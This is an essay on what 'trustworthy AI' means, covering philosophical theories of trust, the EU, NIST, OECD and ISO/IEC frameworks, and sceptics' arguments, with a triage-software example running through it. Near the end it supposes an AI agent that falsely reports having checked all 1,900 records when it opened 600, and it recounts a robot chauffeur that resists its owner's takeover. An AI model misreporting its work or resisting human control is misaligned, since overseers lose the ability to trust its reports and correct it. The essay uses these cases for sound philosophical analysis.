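# Trustworthiness in AI: what the term means, what it covers and why it resists definition

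## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. People have long asked whether doctors, banks and governments are trustworthy, and in recent years they have asked the same about artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2018 an expert group of the European Commission published a first draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, could not trace who coined the phrase "trustworthy AI" but associates its spread with that draft. Policymakers, engineers and investors now use the phrase as a label for systems that meet a list of ethical, legal and technical requirements. Academic interest has also grown. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, searched Google Scholar for "trust in AI" and found 157 results for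 all the years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023.

Philosophers and management researchers had worked on trust for decades before that, mostly on trust between people. An example from a hospital makes their distinctions easier to follow. Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, which is called triage. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026) lists several standard scales for this, such as the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage Scale. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads each new patient's details and flags those who need urgent care. The software could miss a heart attack and leave the patient in the waiting room, or flag so many patients that the flags are useless. A nurse still makes the final decision and answers for it, as *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (2026) also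 describes for AI-assisted triage.

### A trusts B to do X

Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. A is the trustor and B the trustee. Benk and colleagues give the example of a patient who trusts an experienced dentist to do a root canal but not heart surgery. The moral philosopher Annette Baier made the third place something that A values, so that A trusts B with C. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) she applies this to a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. The babysitter means well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents never entrusted anyone with decorating the house. A hospital manager who used the triage system's urgency scores to ration beds would be making a similar mistake.

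The phrase "trustworthy AI" names a trustee but not a trustor or a task. A nurse might be right to trust the triage system to spot sepsis in adults but not in infants, and a single verdict on the system would hide that difference.

Trust also needs something at stake. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. The most common definition in research on AI comes from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 work on trust in automation. They call trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the situation is uncertain and the individual vulnerable (quoted in Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, *To Trust or Distrust AI*,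 2024). Uncertainty is a separate condition from vulnerability. A bad outcome has to be possible but not certain, and the trustor has to see that it is possible.

Checking therefore undermines trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows the car home. By the end, it is hard to call this trust. Much the same is true of a nurse who repeats every assessment from scratch before looking at the system's flag. A nurse who double-checks one patient in twenty probably does trust the system, but nobody has a good account of where the threshold lies.

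### Reliance, betrayal and commitment

People depend on many things that they do not trust in this sense. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because he owed them nothing. Baier writes that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Later writers most often use the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf. If the shelf gives way under a vase, its owner is disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. It would not be odd to feel betrayed by a friend who promised to look after the vase and then sold it.

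*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature has dropped Baier's middle term, "let down". The term is still useful for organisations, because patients who learn that a hospital ignored warnings about its software may feel badly let down without thinking that anyone betrayed them personally.

Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by goodwill. When shoppers learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves, they may have no choice but to go on buying there. They can rely on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards, but they trust the shopkeeper only so far as they count on him to want his customers unharmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* recounts two objections, which suggest that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. We trust strangers without supposing that they feel any particular goodwill towards us, and a confidence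 trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Widening "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness and every other decent motive does not help much. Karen Jones, who once held a version of Baier's view, came to think that this turns the word into a "meaningless catchall".

Hawley dropped motives altogether. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. Being trustworthy in some respect means meeting one's commitments in that respect, whatever the reason. She gives the example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and another who relies on eating the leftovers. The second colleague has no complaint on a day when there are none. But if the two have planned to eat together, with one describing tomorrow's menu and the other looking forward to it, the first owes an apology for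 failing to bring enough to share.

Suppose the developer of the triage system repairs faults promptly, but only because its contract with the hospital carries heavy penalties. On Hawley's account, the developer is trustworthy in that respect. On Baier's, the hospital is merely relying on the developer's fear of the penalties. A buyer who follows Hawley can learn much of what it needs from the contract and the repair log, but to trust in Baier's sense, it would need to know something about what the company cares about.

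Hawley's account also distinguishes being untrustworthy from being unreliable. If the developer has stated plainly that the system is not for children, and the hospital uses it on children anyway, the flags may be wrong half the time without the developer having broken any commitment, though the hospital may well have. But Hawley allows commitments to be implicit, or even unwelcome to the person who has them, which weakens the account because a trustor can predict little from such commitments. Andrew Kirton adds a counterexample. A sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, he trusted them to break a commitment. The case is strange, though, and commitments are still the most practical place to start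 for organisations that sell and run software, because many of their commitments are in writing.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Empirical researchers have mostly focused more on what produces trust than on what it is. Mayer and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature, which listed up to ten factors, and reduced them to three characteristics of the trustee. Ability is the skills that give the trustee influence within a specific domain. Benevolence is how much the trustor believes the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee follows principles the trustor finds acceptable. A fourth factor, propensity to trust, is a characteristic of the trustor, since some people trust more readily than others.

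Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well but has no attachment to the employee might use a confessed mistake against them. A kind mentor with poor judgement might ruin the employee's career by telling the wrong person about it. The factors can vary separately and by degree, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

Among the 1,156 empirical studies of AI that Benk and colleagues collected, 25.9% cite Lee and See's paper and 14.5% cite Mayer and colleagues. The model from Mayer and colleagues is therefore not clearly the one that research on AI uses most, though people often describe it that way for empirical research in general. But Lee and See built on that model, so its influence is wider than its own citations show.

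Two features of the model cause problems when researchers apply it to machines. First, Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition", and not everyone sees triage software that way. Lee and See adapted the factors to automation as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone developed it). Purpose replaces benevolence, but it describes the developer's intentions more than the machine. Second, the three factors describe *perceived* trustworthiness, so two nurses can perceive the same system differently and both be wrong.

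### Deserving trust and receiving it

Trust is an attitude of the trustor and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. The triage system can be both trusted and trustworthy, trusted but not trustworthy, trustworthy but not trusted, or neither.

| | The system catches the urgent cases it should | The system misses many of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurses trust it** | They act on its flags, and urgent patients see a doctor sooner. | They send urgent patients back to the waiting room (misuse). |
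| **Nurses distrust it** | They override good advice, and the hospital has wasted its money (disuse). | They go by their own judgement, as they should. |

The bottom right cell is easy to forget. A hospital that tries to "increase trust in AI" will make things worse there. Scharowski and colleagues note that researchers have studied distrust far less than trust. Distrust is also more than a lack of trust, since a nurse on her first shift may neither trust nor distrust the system.

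The table holds only if nurses act on their attitudes, which they may not. If the hospital orders staff to follow every flag, a nurse who thinks the software is rubbish will still rely on it. For this reason, Benk and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust.

A person's trust in an AI can match its trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition meant to rule this out. It starts with a contract, meaning a stated expectation about what the AI will do, such as "flags at least 95 of every 100 patients who turn out to need urgent care". An AI model is trustworthy to that contract if it can fulfil it. A person's trust in the model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness *causes* the trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

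Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may be right to trust it. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface unchanged, the user would trust the model just as much, so that trust was never warranted. Researchers can test for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, changing how well the model works, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust follows the change in performance, the more of it was warranted.

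Warranted trust differs from trust held for good reasons. A nurse who trusts software because of an impressive trial report, not knowing that the developer falsified it, has what philosophers call justified trust. That trust is not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the report would be the same if the software were worse.

On their account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when the user understands how the model reasons and finds that it fits good reasoning on the task, as with a doctor who backs up a claim with respectable studies. It is extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. If the developer tested the triage system on patients in a wealthy suburb, the results may not carry over to an inner-city hospital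 at night.

Jacovi and colleagues took the idea of a contract partly from Hawley, in whose account the same party makes a commitment and keeps or breaks it. In their version, the model has the *capability* to keep the contract, but they say the *obligation* falls on the developer.

### Who is the trustee?

When a nurse says that she trusts the triage system, the B in "A trusts B to do X" could be the software, the company that developed it, the hospital that installed it or the regulator that allowed it onto the market. Many philosophers would reject the first option because they think a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy. Freiman describes a common way to make sense of such everyday talk, which is to say that someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting its builders and the people who maintain it. The philosopher Mark Ryan, whose analysis Freiman summarises,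 finds three candidates for B in the European guidelines: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole socio-technical system that includes both.

The evidence needed to judge trustworthiness depends on whether the trustee is the software or its developer. For the software, the relevant facts are what share of urgent patients it misses in this hospital's population, for each age group, and whether that share changes over the months. Those figures reveal little about the developer. Judging the company requires knowing whether it disclosed the system's known limits, what it did the last time a customer reported a fault, and whether it tells hospitals before it changes the model. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports an expert panel's recommendation that developers be open about design and training and fit the explanation to its audience, since a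 patient and a trained physician need different things.

Evidence about the hospital is mostly about working conditions, such as whether nurses have time to disagree with a flag and whether anyone has trained them on the cases that the software handles badly. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* recommends a climate in which nurses can report discrepancies without fear, and no test of the software could show whether a hospital has one. Evidence about the regulator is about what it examined before approval, how independent it is of the industry, and whether it can take a product off the market.

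An AI system, its developer and the organisation that uses it may not be equally trustworthy. An accurate system from a candid developer can still harm patients if the hospital department using it has too few staff to read its flags. A careful hospital can also buy a system from a company that hides its failures.

The trustor varies as well. The nurse risks making a wrong decision for which she has to answer, while the patient risks much more, may never see the screen, and often has no choice. Steerling and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 14 health professionals and 12 patients in Swedish primary care and found three main influences on trust. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026) lists these as accurate information from patients, agreement with clinical expertise, and supervision of patients'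 health and safety. Only the second is mainly about the software. The study is small and covers primary care, where the stakes are usually lower than in an emergency department, but these people's trust in "the AI" seems to have depended a good deal on what other people would do.

A patient can hardly inspect error rates, contracts or staffing, so has to go by someone else's judgement, perhaps the nurse's or the regulator's. Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as a legitimate source of trust in an AI model, and add that what makes the expert trustworthy is a question about trust between people.

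## Trustworthiness as a list of properties in official documents

Governments and standards bodies have tried to specify what an AI system must be like before anyone should trust it, and nearly all of them have done so by listing properties. They took this approach from computer security, where it predates the European guidelines by about twenty years.

### From trustworthy computing to trustworthy AI

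Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, begins the history with *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US National Academies. The US National Science Foundation opened a Trusted Computing programme in 2001 and successor programmes in 2004, 2007 and 2011. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which referred to an internal white paper with four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity.

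The first three pillars describe software, while the fourth, business integrity, describes Microsoft. Wing writes that by 2020 "trustworthy" had come to mean six overlapping properties in computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. All six are properties of the system, and business integrity is no longer included. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and the ethical collection and use of data, "and others, yet to be identified". Leaving the list open is honest, but it means nobody could ever establish that a system had met every item.

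Dependable computing, an older tradition, did define trustworthiness. In *Legal Provocations for HCI in the Design and Development of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) quote the computer scientist Brian Randell, who considers a system trustworthy when "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". In the philosophers' terms, this is justified reliance. It involves no goodwill, commitment or possibility of betrayal, so the word always implied less in engineering than in everyday use.

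Lists suit engineers, who can check one property at a time. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a model M of a program has a property P, written M ⊨ P. P might be that the program never reaches a deadlock, where two processes each wait for the other forever. For machine learning, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data, including unseen data that the system will receive in use. For the triage system, P could be "misses fewer than 5 in 100 urgent patients" and D could be the adults who arrive at one hospital. A proof of that would not cover children.

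Someone has to specify D, and they may rely on the same assumptions about unseen patients that went into building the model. Wing recognises this circularity and suggests separate statistical checks as one way to avoid it. She also concedes that some properties, such as transparency and ethics, may be impossible to formalise. So even in the technical part of this tradition, experts can prove or test some properties on the list but must rely on judgement for others.

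### The European guidelines

The European Commission's expert group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a December 2018 draft. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and robust, both technically and in its social environment. Each of these three components is "necessary but not sufficient", according to a summary quoted by The IT Law Wiki.

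The group worked from the abstract to the concrete. It started from fundamental rights and took four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means being open about how an AI system reaches its decisions. It then turned the principles into seven requirements, which Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a short digest, gives as:

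- human oversight, so that people keep control of their own decisions
- safety and technical robustness
- privacy, along with sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, without discrimination
- the wellbeing of society and the environment
- accountability

The last chapter lists questions that developers and users can use to assess a system. For triage software, the broad idea of autonomy might lead to human oversight, and then to the specific question of whether a nurse can overrule a flag.

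This structure gives every requirement a reason, unlike a bare list. The reasoning is loose, though, and nobody could deduce from human dignity how many heart attacks a triage system may miss. Urquhart and colleagues also note that the guidelines involve "multiple and even competing values". If the values compete, no system can satisfy all of them completely, so "necessary" has to mean enough of each. The expert group left others to decide how much is enough. The group also largely set aside the lawful component, assuming that developers would obey the law, and concentrated on ethics and robustness. Binding rules came later, with the EU AI Act.

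The group's 2019 guidelines define "trustworthy AI" as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, so the common complaint that they list requirements without ever defining trustworthiness is too broad. Assaad makes a similar complaint in *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, where she writes that UN, EU, US and Australian policy documents all promote trustworthy AI but never define trust. The 2019 guidelines do have a glossary entry on trust, borrowed from the research literature. It describes trust as beliefs about someone's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on them in a risky situation, or both. The group added there that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and that it wanted trust to extend to everyone involved in making and running a system.

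The group does not connect the two entries. It does not explain why a lawful, ethical and robust system would deserve the attitude described in the glossary, or from whom, or for which tasks. Replacing "trustworthy" with "responsible" or "acceptable" throughout the seven requirements would change nothing that a developer has to do. The critics are therefore right that the concept of trustworthiness adds little to the guidelines, but they are wrong if they mean that the guidelines contain no definitions.

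The requirements may still be sound without a theory of trustworthiness, just as a food inspector can enforce hygiene rules without a theory of wholesomeness. The lack of a theory matters when two requirements conflict or someone proposes an eighth requirement, because people then need to know what the list is for.

### NIST's seven characteristics

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 act, and its use is voluntary. The chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), sets out seven characteristics. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the running example.

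| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | For the triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing without failure for a given time under given conditions. | It flags the patients it should, in this hospital, month after month. |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | If it crashes, staff notice at once and sort patients by hand. |
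| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully. | An intruder cannot change a patient's urgency score. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcome. | A patient can learn that software played a part, and whom to complain to. |
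| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output, and what the output means for them. | The nurse sees that low blood pressure led to the flag. |
| Privacy-enhanced | It safeguards autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation. | The developer cannot browse patients' records. |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address discrimination and concerns about equality and equity. | It does not miss heart attacks more often in women than in men. |

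NIST took its definitions of several components, including reliability, accuracy and safety, from international standards. It says that standards of fairness are complex and hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and applications. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are therefore too generous about fairness when they write that the framework "rigorously defines each of these terms". NIST also does not define trustworthiness as a whole. It comes closest when it remarks that trustworthy systems "often need to be responsive to a multiplicity of criteria" that interested parties value.

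In NIST's diagram, validity and reliability form the base for the other characteristics, because the others are of little use without them. A triage system that flagged patients at random, for example, would treat men and women equally and could run on very little personal data, but it would be worthless. Accountability and transparency appear as a vertical bar beside the other characteristics because they relate to all of them. Transparency doesn't guarantee that a system is accurate or fair, but without it outsiders will struggle to find out.

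The chapter's statement that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics" is harder to reconcile with its statements that trade-offs are usual, that all the characteristics rarely apply in every setting, and that some matter more than others in a given situation. Suppose a hospital scores two triage systems out of ten on each characteristic. The first gets 9 on six of them and 3 on privacy, and the second gets 6 on everything. If the hospital judges each system by its lowest score, the second wins by 6 to 3. If strength in one characteristic can make up for weakness in another, the hospital could average the scores instead, and the first wins by about 8.1 to 6.

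NIST uses no such scores and would probably object to them. Both statements can be true if context determines which characteristics apply and sets a minimum for each. A system that falls below any one minimum fails. If it meets them all, the buyer can trade one characteristic against another above those minimums. This fits NIST's advice to use judgement in choosing metrics and "precise threshold values". It also fits NIST's list of undesirable systems, which includes secure but unfair systems and accurate but opaque ones.

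Someone still has to choose the minimums. NIST points out that analysis can reveal a trade-off and show how large it is, but cannot settle what to do about it. That decision depends on the values that matter in the context, and the people who make it should do so openly and be able to justify it. The framework therefore does not settle whether the hospital should accept a less private database for a better detection rate, and a manager, a nurse and a patient could read the chapter carefully and reach different answers.

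### The OECD principles and the ISO/IEC definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The five principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD presents them as principles for the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI but does not define "trustworthy".

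NIST's characteristics describe what AI systems should be like, but only one of the OECD's principles, on robustness, does this. The others set out what people and organisations should do, such as respect human rights, disclose information and answer for how a system works. For example, the principle of respecting the rule of law applies to the company that sells a triage system rather than to the system.

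ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Its notes give examples of characteristics, including accuracy, availability, privacy, safety and usability. According to the notes, different characteristics apply in different contexts, and the term can apply to organisations as well as to products, services, technology and data.

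This is a real definition because it identifies what the characteristics have in common, which is that stakeholders expect them and someone can check them. It also explains why the lists vary, since passengers expect different things of an aircraft than patients expect of triage software.

The definition's weak point is the word "expectations". A hospital manager may expect the triage system to shorten queues, while a patient expects it not to overlook her, and the definition does not rank these expectations. Expectations can also be too low. Nurses used to bad hospital software may expect so little that a poor system could satisfy them. The definition could be limited to *reasonable* expectations, but someone would then have to say which those are, probably by writing a list.

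The ISO/IEC definition departs from ordinary usage by including the word "verifiable". In ordinary usage, a friend who keeps a secret is trustworthy even if nobody could ever find out. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an excellent triage system is not trustworthy if its developer refuses to release any error rates, because no one can establish that it meets expectations. This is sensible for a buyer, who cannot tell an excellent system from a dangerous one if both are closed to inspection. But it fits poorly with the philosophical accounts, which hold that trust matters most where checking is impossible or would damage the trust. The definition works best when one party verifies and another trusts, as when an auditor checks the triage system so that a patient does not have to.

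### Where the lists agree

| | EU guidelines (2019) | NIST (2023) | OECD (revised 2024) | ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Three components, four principles, seven requirements | Seven characteristics | Five principles | A definition, with example characteristics |
| **Reliability and accuracy** | Under technical robustness | The base for the rest | Under robustness | Examples |
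| **Safety and security** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Examples |
| **Privacy, transparency, accountability** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Examples |
| **Fairness** | Yes | Yes | Yes, under rights and values | Not among the examples |
| **Human oversight** | A requirement of its own | Not a characteristic, but part of the advice on safety | Under rights and values | "Controllability" comes closest |
| **Environment and society** | A requirement of its own | Not a characteristic; elsewhere in the framework | Part of the first principle | Not among the examples |
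| **Obeying the law** | One of three components | Not a characteristic; elsewhere in the framework | Under rights and values | Only if stakeholders expect it |
| **Trustee** | The system, with the people and processes around it | Mainly the system, in its social setting | Mainly the people and organisations | Either |

The documents overlap heavily in the middle of the table, but they may not describe the same concept. CSET compared national guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom and found six terms common to all five: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The countries defined these terms differently, enough in CSET's view to affect whether they can share technology. For instance, they disagreed about what makes a system fair and who is accountable for an accident.

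The six shared terms don't include reliability or validity, although NIST treats those two as the base for everything else. Other countries surely want AI that works, and may use another word for this, such as "robustness", or take it for granted. The list of shared terms is therefore a poor guide to what the documents have in common.

The rows on oversight, the environment and the law differ most. NIST covers these subjects mostly as things for an organisation to manage, while the EU group included them in its definition of trustworthy AI. An accurate, secure and private triage system that used an enormous amount of electricity would conflict with one of the seven European requirements, but might not conflict with any of NIST's seven characteristics.

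The last row matters most in practice, because evidence about software does not show whether its supplier is trustworthy. When a supplier says that its product is trustworthy under one of these documents, the buyer has to ask whether the evidence is about the product or the supplier.

### Changing the list by order

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls on NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan lists this among its "Recommended Policy Actions", not as an order. But NIST evidently treats it as an instruction, since the page that carries its *Executive Summary* (2023) says the plan "tasked" the agency with the revision.

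The framework contains less to remove than the wording suggests. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that it does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST discusses that topic in a separate July 2024 profile on generative AI. The framework does refer to diversity. In the copy in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), one heading prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks, and another item calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The closest reference to climate change is an item on assessing the environmental impact of training and managing models.

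All of these are outside the seven characteristics, so NIST could delete them without changing the seven headings. Within the trustworthiness chapter, NIST is most likely to cut the phrase "concerns for equality and equity", which the chapter includes in its description of fairness.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is under way. Meanwhile, the agency has begun to apply the existing characteristics to particular sectors. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced plans for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, but did not include a draft. The profile will use the characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF". The note stresses predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, explainability and safe failure, and does not mention fairness, bias or privacy. The omission may only reflect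 the note's examples, many of which are about industrial plants and power supply. But US policy also counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, and a hospital could not leave out fairness, bias or privacy.

The wording has changed faster than the content. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", and NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page now describes testing for "Trustworthy SI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an older topic page with a new title, still uses the framework's old name.

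Removing a reference is more serious than changing a name, but it does not show that the definition was meaningless. Governments amend building codes by order, and the term "safe building" still has a meaning afterward. The lists were always partly political. The EU group revised its text after a public consultation, and NIST held workshops and took comments on two drafts. The OECD added a reference to misinformation to its principles in 2024, a year before the White House asked NIST to remove any such references.

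The administration argues that government policy should protect free speech and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". Even someone who rejects that description could defend removing environmental impact. It may belong in a different document, because the triage system's energy use has no bearing on whether a nurse should act on its flags. Removing the item on diverse teams is harder to defend. NIST says it included the item because people with different backgrounds bring different assumptions into the open and notice different problems. If that is right, the item is partly about finding errors, and deleting it could make a system less reliable, when reliability is at the base of NIST's own diagram.

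An order can change what an agency asks of developers, but not whether a system deserves trust. If the triage system misses more heart attacks in women than in men, it deserves less trust from women, whether or not the word "equity" appears in the framework. The practical risk is to people who use the official list instead of deciding what they need. A hospital whose contract requires software to be "trustworthy as defined by NIST" may find that the phrase means something else after the revision. The hospital would do better to cite version 1.0 and specify the maximum share of urgent patients the system may miss, with separate figures for women, men and each age group.

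## Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

The official lists all rest on the assumption that an AI system is the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. Several philosophers deny this. In their view, a triage system can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, however safe or well made it is, just as a staircase can't be generous.

Their argument runs:

1. Only something with goodwill, commitments or the ability to respond to being trusted can be trustworthy.
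2. AI systems have none of these.
3. Therefore AI systems can be reliable or unreliable, but not trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Philosophers disagree about which quality in the first premise is essential, but the conclusion follows whichever they choose, as long as AI lacks all of them.

Triage software is an easy case for the sceptics, because all it does is turn a patient's details into a flag. An AI agent is a harder case. It takes instructions in ordinary language, carries out a task with many steps, and reports on what it did. Suppose a manager at the hospital tells an agent every Monday to compare the past week's flags with the patients' final diagnoses, list the urgent cases that the triage system missed, and describe how it did the check. One Monday the agent reports that it went through all 1,900 records, but its logs show that it opened only 600.

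### Three versions of the argument

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, put the argument most bluntly. In a 2019 op-ed, reproduced in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. (His charge that the label is a marketing story is a separate matter.)

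Metzinger gives little support for this beyond a warning that good, robust AI will help an untrustworthy corporation or government to behave unethically. The warning is sound, since accurate triage software would be very useful to a hospital that wanted to turn away expensive patients. But Metzinger is calling a corporation untrustworthy, and a corporation isn't a human. He may mean the people who run it. Even so, anyone who says that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy needs to explain how institutions fit that claim, and the explanation might allow for other nonhuman things too.

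Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into five components: A is confident that B will do X, believes that B is competent to do it, is vulnerable if B does not, may feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks that B has the right kind of motive. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three. A nurse can be confident in the triage system and believe it competent, and her patients are vulnerable to its mistakes. He denies that AI can meet the last two.

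Theories of trust differ on what motive, if any, a trustee needs. Affective theories such as Baier's require goodwill, which Ryan argues AI lacks because it feels nothing, and so nothing matters to it. On normative theories, the trustee acts because it ought to, given its relationship with the trustor, and others can blame it if it fails. Ryan argues that blaming an AI system makes no sense. Rational theories require no motive, since they treat trust as a prediction about what the trustee will do. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan says that this is only reliance.

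He supports that last claim with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example, similar to Baier's poisoner, of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust that person. For example, former enemies can sign a peace treaty despite a dismal record on both sides.

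Ryan discusses betrayal using a case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, then resists when Tavani tries to take over. Tavani feels let down but concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because Johnny's programming left no alternative. Ryan concludes that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

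How persuasive this argument is depends on what the reader already means by "trust". Someone who uses the word to mean a well-founded prediction will say that the employer's staff do trust him, to that extent, and Potter's example will not persuade them. Ryan shows that AI does not meet the criteria of the theories of trust most philosophers hold, but he does less to show that everyone else should accept those theories.

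*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Al, 2023) comes closer to an independent reason by asking what trust is for. People need one another's help, which makes them vulnerable. Trust reduces this vulnerability because a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act. In a blog post about the article, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al says that a friend keeps a secret because we trust them, whereas relying on a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's algorithm doesn't make it recommend better videos.

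This version needs no theory of consciousness, and it handles the cases that are difficult for Metzinger's. Al thinks that dogs can respond to trust, and that institutions can too, through the people in them. He even says that a hospital with perfect care would not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust. Many patients would accept such a hospital, but his account still gives a usable test, which is whether the trustee acts differently because someone is counting on it. The triage system fails this test. If anything, a nurse's trust makes its errors more dangerous, because she stops looking for them.

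### Who answers for a failure

The sceptics also have a practical worry that people who call a machine trustworthy may hold the machine, rather than its makers, responsible when it fails. Freiman presents this as the main risk of ignoring the sceptics, because it could weaken the institutions that hold people accountable and liable.

Ryan quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because its software had made the decision. In Freiman's summary, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet people hold them to account, often by keeping records of who did what. She wants software companies to answer for their products as car companies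 do. *AI vs “AI”*, an essay on the Technology and Society website, mimics the excuses a company might prefer to make, such as that the car drives itself but the driver should have been paying attention, or that the company built the system but it then learned things.

Ryan cites no evidence that calling AI "trustworthy" draws attention away from the people responsible for it. People call ladders trustworthy without forgetting that somebody made them. His preferred term, "reliable", could also help a company shift blame, since a developer could insist that its software is reliable and that a careless nurse must have misused it.

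The worry is more plausible for the agent. When the manager confronts it with the logs, it may well apologize and say it should have read every record. This looks like someone taking responsibility, and a manager who accepts the apology may never ask who set the agent up or why nobody was comparing its reports with its logs.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports an argument by Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt that talk of trust in AI could erode trust in physicians. Doctors will sometimes be less accurate than software, and if trust comes to mean accuracy, their motives and judgement will seem to count for less.

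### Trustworthiness without goodwill

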